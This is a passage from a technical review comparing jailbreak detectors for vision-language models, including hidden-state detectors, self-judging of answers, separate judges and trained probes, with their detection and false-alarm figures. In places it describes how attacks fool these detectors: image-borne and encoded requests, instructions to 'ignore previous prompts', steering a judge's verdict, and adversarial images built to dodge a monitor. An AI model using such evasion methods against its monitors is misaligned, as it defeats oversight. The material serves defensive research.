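Jiang and colleagues found that HiddenDetect performed much better than both a "self-detection" baseline and GPT-4V. But Gan and colleagues found that a model judging its own answers caught more attacks than HiddenDetect in six of ten cases. The two tests counted different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

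### Judging the query

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can't See the Forest for the Trees*, tested nine multimodal models as judges of 1,500 image-text pairs. They showed each model the image and asked whether the accompanying sentence was safe, yes or no. In 1,000 of the pairs, the image and the text are harmless separately but unsafe together. For example, one text asks the model to sell "it" to children, and only the image shows what "it" is. In the other 500, the image or the text looks unsafe but the pair is harmless, such as a request to print the first chapter of an out-of-copyright book.

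The table gives results for six of the models and for human judges. It leaves out the unsafe pairs that contain instruction attacks. The AUROC values are calculated with the formula for a yes/no rule and don't come from the paper.

| Judge | Unsafe pairs flagged | Harmless pairs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.9% | 58.9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 75.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.2% | 59.2% | 0.61 |
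| Claude 3 | 100% | 98.9% | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 0.50 |
| Humans | 90.7% | 4.8% | 0.93 |

Most of the models barely beat guessing. Claude 3 and LLaVA flagged almost everything, so their high detection rates mean little. The pairs are deliberately difficult, though, and even these models would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary questions. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

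Wang and colleagues list judging by only one part of the input as one of the most common causes of error. The judge receives the same misleading query as the model it protects, and it misses the harm if it doesn't combine the image with the text. HiddenDetect's poor results on SIUO, a benchmark of queries that are harmful only when the image and text are combined, suggest that it has the same weakness.

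A judge can also follow instructions inside the query. The unsafe pairs include a group of instruction attacks, which use role-play, leading questions, or commands to ignore previous prompts and repeat a false health claim. InstructBLIP flagged 43.9% of this group and 66.1% of the other unsafe pairs, while Bard flagged 61.4% and 73.8%. But GPT-4V, GPT-4o, LLaVA and Qwen-VL flagged a larger share of the instruction attacks than of the other pairs, so the judges did not generally follow the instructions. These instructions were meant to change the model's answer to the query rather than a judge's verdict. An attacker who knew about the judge could add an instruction to begin with "Yes", which would be a harder test. HiddenDetect doesn't ask the model for a verdict, so an instruction can't dictate one, although any added text can still shift the hidden states.

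A yes/no judge also lacks an adjustable threshold. When Wang and colleagues added a system prompt that told the model to answer safely, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 80.9% of all the unsafe pairs, up from 75.0%, but also 68.8% of the harmless ones, up from 60.7%. The prompt made the judge stricter but no better at telling the two groups apart. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities could use the probability of "No" as a score and set a threshold for it.

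### Judging the answer

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, propose a method called ECSO, in which the model checks its own answer. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the query as usual.
2. It receives the image, the request and its answer, and says yes or no to whether the answer is harmful, unsafe or unethical.
3. If it says yes, it writes a caption of the image that covers what the request needs.
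4. It answers again from the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Only the second step detects anything. The last two repair the answer, and they depend on the finding that these models refuse more reliably without an image. On VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions with harmless pictures, four of five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. When Gou and colleagues removed the pictures, all five did so nearly every time.

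An answer should be easier to judge than a query because it can reveal a harmful request hidden in the query. A model that complies with a FigStep query writes out the steps in plain text, and one that complies with an MML query has to decode the request first. Judging the answer may therefore have an important advantage over HiddenDetect, which reads the hidden state before the reply begins and caught no MML attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, none of these studies tested ECSO on MML.

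Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful, and asked five models, including LLaVA itself, to classify them as harmful or harmless. LLaVA classified more than 95% correctly, so it caught at least 90% of the harmful answers even if every mistake was a missed one. Accuracy was about the same whether or not the model was given the image.

The results on MM-SafetyBench imply a lower minimum. With images that combined a generated picture and writing, the share of harmless answers rose from 48.8% to 86.4% over eight scenarios. (The paper prints 32.1% as the starting average, but its figures for the separate scenarios average 48.8%, which also matches the gain it reports.) The share of harmful answers therefore fell from 51.2% to 13.6%. ECSO changes only the answers it flags, so it must have flagged at least

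$$1 - \frac{13.6}{51.2} = 73\%$$

of the harmful ones. The true rate could be higher, since some second answers may have been harmful too.

False alarms were rare on ordinary questions. On MM-Vet's 218 questions, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly flagged one of its answers (0.46%) and Qwen-VL-Chat flagged ten (4.59%). A false alarm does less harm with ECSO than it would if the model refused, because the user still gets an answer based on the caption. LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.6 on MM-Vet with ECSO and 30.0 when it refused every flagged query.

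ECSO depends heavily on the language model's ability to identify and neutralise unsafe queries, as Gou and colleagues acknowledge. The image also remains in the input when the model judges its answer. Gou and colleagues' finding that the image makes little difference may not hold for images that an attacker has optimised to produce compliance, which their two main safety benchmarks don't include. Leaving the image out of the judging step would be an easy precaution. An attacker could also ask for an encoded answer, which the judge would have to decode.

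### Bringing in a separate judge

One reason to use a separate model as the judge is that an image optimised against LLaVA may have little effect on it. The judge can also be stronger than the model it protects. But it may not understand a disguised request that the protected model understands, and using it means running or paying for a second model.

*SALLIE* compared HiddenDetect with separate judge models on jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images. GPT-4.1-Mini had the best overall F1, at 0.93. On image attacks, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had an F1 of 0.54 and HiddenDetect 0.11. With no false alarms, those scores would mean catching 37% and 6% of the attacks.

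The comparison is somewhat unfair to HiddenDetect because *SALLIE* tested it at a very strict threshold but took Gemini's verdicts as given, and because the attacks included prompt injections. But Gemini's 0.54 is a modest score for a commercial model, so using a separate judge does not necessarily solve the problem of attacks in images.

### The comparison on attacks that worked

Gan and colleagues tested both HiddenDetect and ECSO on successful attacks against four models. They limited false alarms to 5% for LLaVA-1.5 and Janus-Pro, and presumably for the other two models as well. Their table shows how often each attack succeeded before they removed the failed attempts.

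| Model | Attack | Attack success rate | Caught by HiddenDetect | Caught by ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | JailBreakV | 79.5% | 33.5% | 42.1% |
| | FigStep | 91.2% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| | JAMLLM | 90.4% | 34.0% | 63.2% |
| Janus-Pro | JailBreakV | 88.1% | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| | FigStep | 92.3% | 62.4% | 12.4% |
| | JAMLLM | 96.4% | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | JailBreakV | 45.1% | 54.5% | 92.8% |
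| | JAMLLM | 65.7% | 36.3% | 9.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | JailBreakV | 41.1% | 77.5% | 32.4% |
| | JAMLLM | 75.3% | 65.3% | 48.0% |

ECSO does better in six of the ten cases, but HiddenDetect has a slightly higher average, at 52.1% against 49.8%. ECSO is also much less consistent, catching 92.8% of JailBreakV attacks on Qwen2-VL but only 9.1% of JAMLLM attacks on the same model. Gan and colleagues don't explain ECSO's failures. JAMLLM optimises the image, so on Qwen2-VL the image may have influenced the model's judgement of its answer as well as the answer itself. That can't be the whole explanation, since ECSO did well against JAMLLM on LLaVA and Janus-Pro.

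Gan and colleagues were proposing a detector of their own, which beat both, so they had no obvious reason to favour ECSO over HiddenDetect.

The 5% limit on false alarms may also understate ECSO's lead on LLaVA. If ECSO performed as it did in Gou and colleagues' test, it wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of MM-Vet, the same set of harmless queries, while HiddenDetect could wrongly flag up to 5%.

ECSO's detection rates on LLaVA are still far below the 90% we would expect from the accuracy Gou and colleagues report. Part of the gap may arise because Gan and colleagues label an answer a jailbreak whenever the model does not clearly reject the request, even if the answer is vague or evasive. A judge that calls such an answer harmless may well be right, but Gan and colleagues count its verdict as a miss.

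### Why failed attacks change the ranking

When a model refuses a malicious query, a method that judges the answer, such as ECSO, should label the refusal harmless. HiddenDetect will often flag the same query because the refusal signal is strong. If a test counts every unflagged malicious query as a miss, it penalizes ECSO but not HiddenDetect in these cases, even though the user receives a refusal either way.

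Suppose that an attack succeeds at a rate $a$, and that a detector catches a share $d$ of the successful attempts and $e$ of the failed ones. Its detection rate on all attempts is

$$a\,d + (1-a)\,e$$

For JailBreakV on Qwen2-VL, take the extreme case in which HiddenDetect flags every failed attempt ($e=1$) and ECSO flags none ($e=0$):

$$\text{HiddenDetect: } 0.451 \times 0.545 + 0.549 = 79.5\%$$

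$$\text{ECSO: } 0.451 \times 0.928 = 41.9\%$$

HiddenDetect would now score much higher than ECSO, although ECSO caught far more of the attacks that worked. The share of all attempts that end in an undetected jailbreak is $a(1-d)$, which is 20.5% with HiddenDetect and 3.2% with ECSO. A test on all attempts could therefore rank HiddenDetect first even though it lets through six times as many jailbreaks.

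The same extreme assumption reverses the ranking for two of the three attacks on LLaVA:

| Attack on LLaVA-1.5 | HiddenDetect on all attempts, at most | ECSO on all attempts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 47.1% | 33.5% |
| FigStep | 59.1% | 54.4% |
| JAMLLM | 40.3% | 57.1% |

Accounting for failed attacks doesn't reverse the JAMLLM result on LLaVA or either of ECSO's wins on Janus-Pro, because those attacks succeed so often that the failures have little effect. Testing only successful attacks can therefore explain only part of ECSO's lead.

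The detection rate on successful attacks is the better measure for a defender who wants to prevent harmful answers, because catching a query that the model would have refused doesn't prevent one. Someone trying to identify users who repeatedly misuse a system has reason to count failed attempts too.

Jiang and colleagues did not filter their malicious queries by whether they worked. Their self-detection baseline cites Gou and colleagues' paper, but they don't say whether it judged queries or answers. If it judged answers, even a perfect judge could have scored badly. On a set where the model complies with a share $a$ of the malicious queries, a judge that flags every harmful answer and nothing else has an AUROC of

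$$\frac{1+a}{2}$$

The baseline scored 0.630 on XSTest with LLaVA. A perfect answer judge would get that score if LLaVA complied with 26% of the unsafe prompts. XSTest's unsafe prompts are direct requests in text, so a low compliance rate would not be surprising.

AUROC also puts a yes/no judge at a disadvantage, because the judge can't rank queries that get the same verdict. If ECSO catches 59.6% of FigStep attacks with 0.46% false alarms, its AUROC is only 0.80. HiddenDetect's AUROC on FigStep images was above 0.80 in Jiang and colleagues' test, yet ECSO caught slightly more of them than HiddenDetect did in Gan and colleagues' test at the 5% limit. The two tests used different versions of LLaVA, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how the choice of measure can change which detector scores better.

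### The cost in time

A model must finish its answer before it can judge it. Gan and colleagues found that ECSO raised the average processing time for a FigStep query from 12.08 seconds with no detector to 15.12 seconds on LLaVA, and from 4.29 to 5.36 seconds on Janus-Pro, an increase of about 25% on both models. It isn't clear whether these times include the caption and second answer that ECSO generates when the model judges its first answer unsafe.

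For a user, the delay before the first word may matter more than the total response time. Chat systems usually display an answer as the model writes it, but ECSO has to hold the answer back until the model has finished and judged it. On LLaVA, this means a user may wait up to 15 seconds for an answer that would otherwise start to appear almost immediately.

HiddenDetect makes its decision before the model writes anything. Liang and colleagues found that it took 0.39 to 0.86 seconds per query, depending on the model. They also timed JailGuard, which makes the model answer several altered versions of a query, and it took 15.22 seconds on LLaVA. JailGuard took 84.27 seconds on LLaVA in Gan and colleagues' test, so the two studies' times aren't directly comparable. Gan and colleagues' own detector also needs only one pass over the query and took 1.02 seconds on LLaVA, which is a better guide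 to HiddenDetect's speed under their conditions than Liang and colleagues' figures.

HiddenDetect adds very little work for a harmless query because it can reuse the pass the model makes to read the query anyway. If it flags a query, it saves the time needed to write an answer. Asking the model to judge the query takes more work than HiddenDetect but less than asking it to judge its own answer, since the model must process a separate prompt but write only one word.

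ECSO's main practical advantage is that it needs no white-box access, so customers of a commercial model can run all four steps through an ordinary interface.

A developer who hosts the model could use both, with HiddenDetect screening the query and ECSO checking any answer. Gan and colleagues did not test this, but the combination would catch at least as many malicious queries as the better detector in each case, which averages 63.8% over the ten cases, compared with 52.1% for HiddenDetect alone. The combined false alarm rate could exceed 5%, and ECSO's check would still delay every answer to a harmless query.

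## Does training on a few hundred examples remove the failures?

HiddenDetect compares a model's hidden states with a fixed vector built from 20 refusal words. When it misses an attack, either the hidden states contain no usable sign of the attack or the vector fails to detect it. Training a detector on examples of the same hidden states can help show which. Three research groups have trained such detectors for vision-language models, and all three detectors beat HiddenDetect in the groups' own tests, which suggests that the fixed vector is the main problem. But the trained detectors raise many false alarms on kinds of harmless queries missing from their training data.

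### A classifier at every layer

Liang and colleagues train a linear classifier at each layer on 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries, none of them disguised as a jailbreak. The harmful texts are from AdvBench and the harmless ones are from GQA, a set of questions about images. An image generator supplies a matching picture for each text. The classifier at layer $\ell$ turns the hidden state into a probability that the query is unsafe:

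$$p_\ell = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell)}}$$

The vector $w_\ell$ serves as a refusal direction, but it comes from labelled queries and can differ from layer to layer. Liang and colleagues keep the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate and collect the probabilities from those layers in a list $p$.

They then fit an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, to the lists from 320 harmless queries. It learns how the probabilities usually vary together across layers when a query is harmless. The detection score is the squared error of the rebuilt list $\hat p$:

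$$\delta = \|\hat p - p\|^2$$

Jailbreaks tend to get probabilities between those of harmless and openly harmful queries. The autoencoder has not learned to rebuild such lists, so its reconstruction error is large. Fitting both parts takes about 14 seconds.

When the harmless questions come from SEED-Bench, the average AUROC over five attacks is 0.9999 on all three models. At 1% false alarms, the detector catches at least 99.8% of every attack, including MML, which HiddenDetect missed entirely. When they come from MM-Vet2, the average AUROC is 0.980 on LLaVA, 0.982 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.968 on CogVLM, compared with about 0.81 for HiddenDetect.

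The small drop from 0.9999 to 0.98 may come with a large rise in false alarms. Liang and colleagues set LLaVA's threshold at 0.075, the 90th percentile of a separate harmless sample. Their F1 score implies that this threshold flags about 10 of the 400 SEED-Bench questions, or 2.4%. But the average MM-Vet2 question has an error of 0.107, which is above the threshold. The paper doesn't report what share of MM-Vet2 questions exceed it, but a gamma distribution with the same mean and spread would put about 43% above it. Estimates for the other two models are similar.

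MML also remains a problem on CogVLM. Against MM-Vet2, the AUROC is 0.891, so about 11% of the harmless questions score higher than a typical MML attack. The attacks all score between 0.19 and 0.26, while harmless questions score as high as 0.55. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the trained detector would probably miss all or nearly all of these attacks, as HiddenDetect does.

### Are the layer scores the problem, or the way they are combined?

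Liang and colleagues ran an ablation that helps separate these possibilities. They changed what the autoencoder receives, and in another variant removed it. The table gives the range of average AUROCs over the three models:

| Layer information | How it is combined | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifiers | Autoencoder | 0.9999 |
| HiddenDetect's features | Autoencoder | 0.629 to 0.813 |
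| Raw hidden states | Autoencoder | 0.151 to 0.483 |
| Trained classifiers | Flag if any layer exceeds its own threshold | 0.710 to 0.879 |

HiddenDetect's own scoring averaged 0.828 over the three models, which is higher than the autoencoder's average would have been even if every model had reached 0.813. So combining the layer scores more flexibly doesn't improve detection, at least when the autoencoder is trained only on harmless examples. The autoencoder does even worse on the raw hidden states, where it often reconstructs attacks more accurately than harmless questions. The trained classifiers seem to help by discarding most of what the hidden states contain.

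The ablation leaves out the simplest comparison, adding up the trained probabilities as HiddenDetect adds up its layer scores. The variant without the autoencoder is cruder than a sum. If its AUROC comes from a single yes/no verdict per query, and it catches every attack, then scores of 0.710 and 0.879 mean it flags 58% and 24% of the harmless questions. A sum might do much better, and if it did, the learned directions alone would explain most of the gain.

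Training can also make a detector worse. Liang and colleagues tested a version of GradSafe, the gradient-based detector, that was trained on labelled ToxicChat messages. The training raised its average AUROC on CogVLM from 0.755 to 0.892, but lowered it on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.953 to 0.854, because the AUROC on JOOD attacks dropped from 0.915 to 0.357.

### Finding what holds back a refusal

Unlike Liang and colleagues, Gan and colleagues train on successful jailbreaks. They first look for the few entries of a layer's hidden state whose removal makes the model start its reply with "Sorry". A mask $m$ has one value between 0 and 1 for each entry and scales the layer's output:

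$$h' = (1 - m) \odot h$$

A value of 1 removes an entry and a value of 0 leaves it alone. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\lambda \sum_i m_i \; - \; \log P(\text{"Sorry"} \mid h')$$

The first term keeps the mask small, and the second rewards a high probability of "Sorry". On LLaVA-1.5, the detector looks at every fifth layer and keeps the entries with a mask value above 0.4, which make up under 2% of the entries in those layers. A linear classifier then uses the kept entries to separate jailbreaks from harmless queries.

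To check the masks, Gan and colleagues removed the selected entries in one layer at a time while LLaVA processed 500 successful jailbreaks. The probability of "Sorry" rose from at most 0.1% to between 25% and 46%. Removing five times as many random entries left it at 0.5% or less. Random entries are a weak control, since the masks were trained to select entries with this effect. Still, the result shows that a small part of the hidden state can suppress a refusal, which is consistent with the jailbreak direction that Wei and colleagues found.

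The detector's success depends on which attacks it learns from. These are the shares it caught on LLaVA with at most 5% false alarms on MM-Vet, the source of its harmless training examples:

| Attacks in training | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |

HiddenDetect caught 34% to 55% of the same attacks. JailBreakV includes attacks made with FigStep, so the 100% on FigStep in the first row is not a test on a new attack. Neither version of the detector was trained on JAMLLM, which optimises the image, but the version trained on the mixed collection catches far more JAMLLM attacks than the version trained on FigStep alone.

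The harmless training examples matter just as much. Gan and colleagues kept JailBreakV as the source of attacks and changed only the harmless set. On LLaVA, these were the false-positive rates:

| Harmless set in training | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts | ScreenSpots | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| MM-Bench | 16.8% | 0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
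| Text prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

MM-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions, and the text prompts have no images. Gan and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to detect these superficial differences from JailBreakV instead of learning to recognise harm. On MiniGPT-4, training with MM-Bench led the classifier to flag 86.5% of the text prompts.

The masks reduce this problem. With MM-Vet as the harmless set, a classifier that used every entry in the selected layers flagged 44.2% of the text prompts, while the masked version flagged 1.9%. The unmasked classifier also caught fewer JAMLLM attacks, 87.4% compared with 94.2%.

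The 1.9% may be optimistic for a new dataset, because Gan and colleagues chose the mask cutoffs that gave the best worst-case accuracy over six datasets, including the ones they describe as unseen. The cutoff matters on Janus-Pro, where the detector flagged 4.4% of the text prompts with a cutoff of 0.2, 31.8% with 0.1 and 15.3% with 0.4. Training the masks towards "Unfortunately" instead of "Sorry" raised the rate at 0.2 to 27.8%, so this method also depends on the choice of refusal word.

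The detector still flags some safe prompts about alarming subjects. On LLaVA, it flagged 17% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 39% of those in OR-Bench, another test for mistaken refusals. It sometimes flagged a request to list key events from World War II.

Gan and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing layers: evenly spaced, random, the first layers, the last layers, and layers around 20, a range taken from Jiang and colleagues' HiddenDetect. Evenly spaced layers did best in most settings on LLaVA and Janus-Pro. The layers around 20 did much worse on Janus-Pro, but Gan and colleagues seem not to have run HiddenDetect's selection rule on that model. The result is therefore better evidence about reusing another model's layers than about the rule.

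The detector also performed fairly well against an attacker who knew how it worked. Gan and colleagues optimised images to produce harmful answers while keeping the masked entries close to their original values, and the detector caught 90.3% of these attacks. They do not report how many of the attacks still made the model comply.

### Why unfamiliar harmless queries look like attacks

Liang and colleagues' autoencoder is a one-class detector, which learns what harmless queries look like and flags anything different. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this design confuses unfamiliar queries with malicious ones. They demonstrated the problem on JailDAM, which also uses an autoencoder but applies it to the outputs of a separate image-and-text model instead of the protected model's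 hidden states.

They trained JailDAM on MM-Vet and tested it on MM-SafetyBench attacks. The AUROC was 0.913 with other MM-Vet questions as the harmless set, but fell to 0.706 when they added medical image questions and text-only instructions to that set. The average error was 0.099 for MM-Vet questions, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. JailDAM treats inputs with higher error as more suspicious, so on average it rated the harmless medical questions as slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

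Hua and colleagues' remedy is to compare each query with malicious examples as well as harmless ones:

$$s(x) = d(x, \text{harmless}) - d(x, \text{malicious})$$

Suppose a medical question is at a distance of 6 from the harmless examples and 8 from the malicious ones. A one-class detector with a threshold of 4 would flag it, but the question's contrastive score is 6 − 8 = −2. A jailbreak at a distance of 6 from the harmless examples and 3 from the malicious ones has a score of 6 − 3 = 3.

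Hua and colleagues take the hidden state at the last position in one middle layer and use a small trained network to reduce it to 256 numbers. One version of their detector measures the distance to the 50th-nearest example of each kind. Another models each training dataset as a cluster and measures the distance to the nearest cluster. Both learn from about 2,000 queries, more than the other two groups used.

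Their test includes HiddenDetect. The harmless queries come from XSTest, FigTxt and VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs. None of these sources is in the training data. The table compares HiddenDetect with the nearest-example version, averaged over 20 training runs:

| Model | Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
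| LLaVA-1.6 | HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| | Nearest examples, layer 16 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | HiddenDetect | 0.799 | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| | Nearest examples, layer 21 | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| InternVL3 | HiddenDetect | 0.759 | 68.7% | 57.1% |
| | Nearest examples, layer 21 | 0.926 | 97.5% | 15.5% |

The trained detector is better in every column, but it still flags 10% to 18% of the harmless queries. That rate has a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points across random starting points for training.

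Most of the AUROC gain on LLaVA doesn't depend on the trained network. When Hua and colleagues compared the full hidden states at layer 16 with the same examples, the AUROC was 0.961, compared with 0.901 for HiddenDetect. Two simple classifiers that used a general-purpose image-and-text model reached only about 0.6. The protected model's own hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information that HiddenDetect misses.

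Some of that information may be in layers that HiddenDetect leaves out. Hua and colleagues found that layers 13 to 16 of LLaVA separated the two groups best, while HiddenDetect uses layers 16 to 29. Both findings can be right, because comparing hidden states directly doesn't depend on the output matrix.

Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. When the training data included no examples of these attacks, the cluster version classified only 11.2% of them correctly on LLaVA. Adding 5 to 10 examples improved detection sharply, with little or no loss of performance on the other data. This fix requires someone to notice the new attack first.

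### What a probe learns from two datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes (simple classifiers that read hidden states) on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. All the prompts were text, and each probe learned from one harmless and one malicious dataset. The probes classified held-out prompts from the same two datasets with about 99% accuracy or higher, but they caught 0% to 43% of the prompts in two malicious datasets absent from training.

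To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but at most about 17% after the researchers reworded them. This suggests that the probes were often detecting the style of the instructions rather than harm. Simple word-count classifiers, which have no access to hidden states, also did well when the test prompts came from the training datasets.

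A probe trained on a few hundred examples can learn the wrong distinction because many directions fit the training data equally well. With 4,096 entries in the hidden state, a linear classifier can almost always separate 200 training queries perfectly, even if the labels are random. If every malicious example is a command and every harmless one is a question, the direction for commands fits the data as well as the direction for harm.

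Liang and colleagues' training data has a similar weakness, because the malicious examples are commands from AdvBench and the benign ones are questions from GQA. Their classifiers passed 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, and they suggest that images help the safety concept emerge early. The difference between commands and questions could explain the early accuracy just as well. Wang and colleagues' probes reached 94% to 98% accuracy from the first layer alone.

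Three of the models could recognise harm when asked, even though the probes failed. Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether prompts were safe, and their accuracy was at least 96.5% on every dataset. But the question itself may cause the model to judge whether a prompt is safe, so the hidden state from an ordinary query may not contain that judgement.

Their training data was also unusually narrow. Fomin's classifiers, trained on many datasets at once, lost 8 to 16.5 percentage points of AUROC on a new dataset, a much smaller drop. In the comparison with perplexity, a linear probe trained on varied prompts beat HiddenDetect on three of four text models.

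### Probes for deployed models

Probes for deployed models depend on data in the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes can monitor for misuse with little compute, because they reuse a model's internal states instead of having a second language model process its full output. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a probe for one model and one fixed policy on cyber misuse, with labels from a language model acting as a judge. Covering another harm, such as help with biological weapons, would require suitable training data, a clear policy and separate tests. It is not yet known whether the probe works on other deployed systems.

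### What the examples have to cover

Training helps mainly by finding directions that fit the model and the layer, which a list of refusal words can't guarantee. In these tests, the trained directions catch most of the attacks HiddenDetect missed, and training them takes a few hundred to 2,000 examples and little computation. But gaps in the examples can cause errors. Training on a narrow set of attacks can leave other attacks undetected, and training on a narrow set of harmless queries can cause false alarms on ordinary requests.

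More examples from the same source would do little to fix either problem. The harmless set needs to include images, plain text, innocent subjects that sound alarming, and the formats that attackers use. None of the three groups reports testing its detector on harmless FigStep images or harmless MML puzzles.

Developers also have to update the harmless examples as people use the model in new ways. If a developer starts offering help with medical scans, a trained detector may need examples of those questions before it can tell them from attacks. HiddenDetect would also need some, but only to check its threshold.
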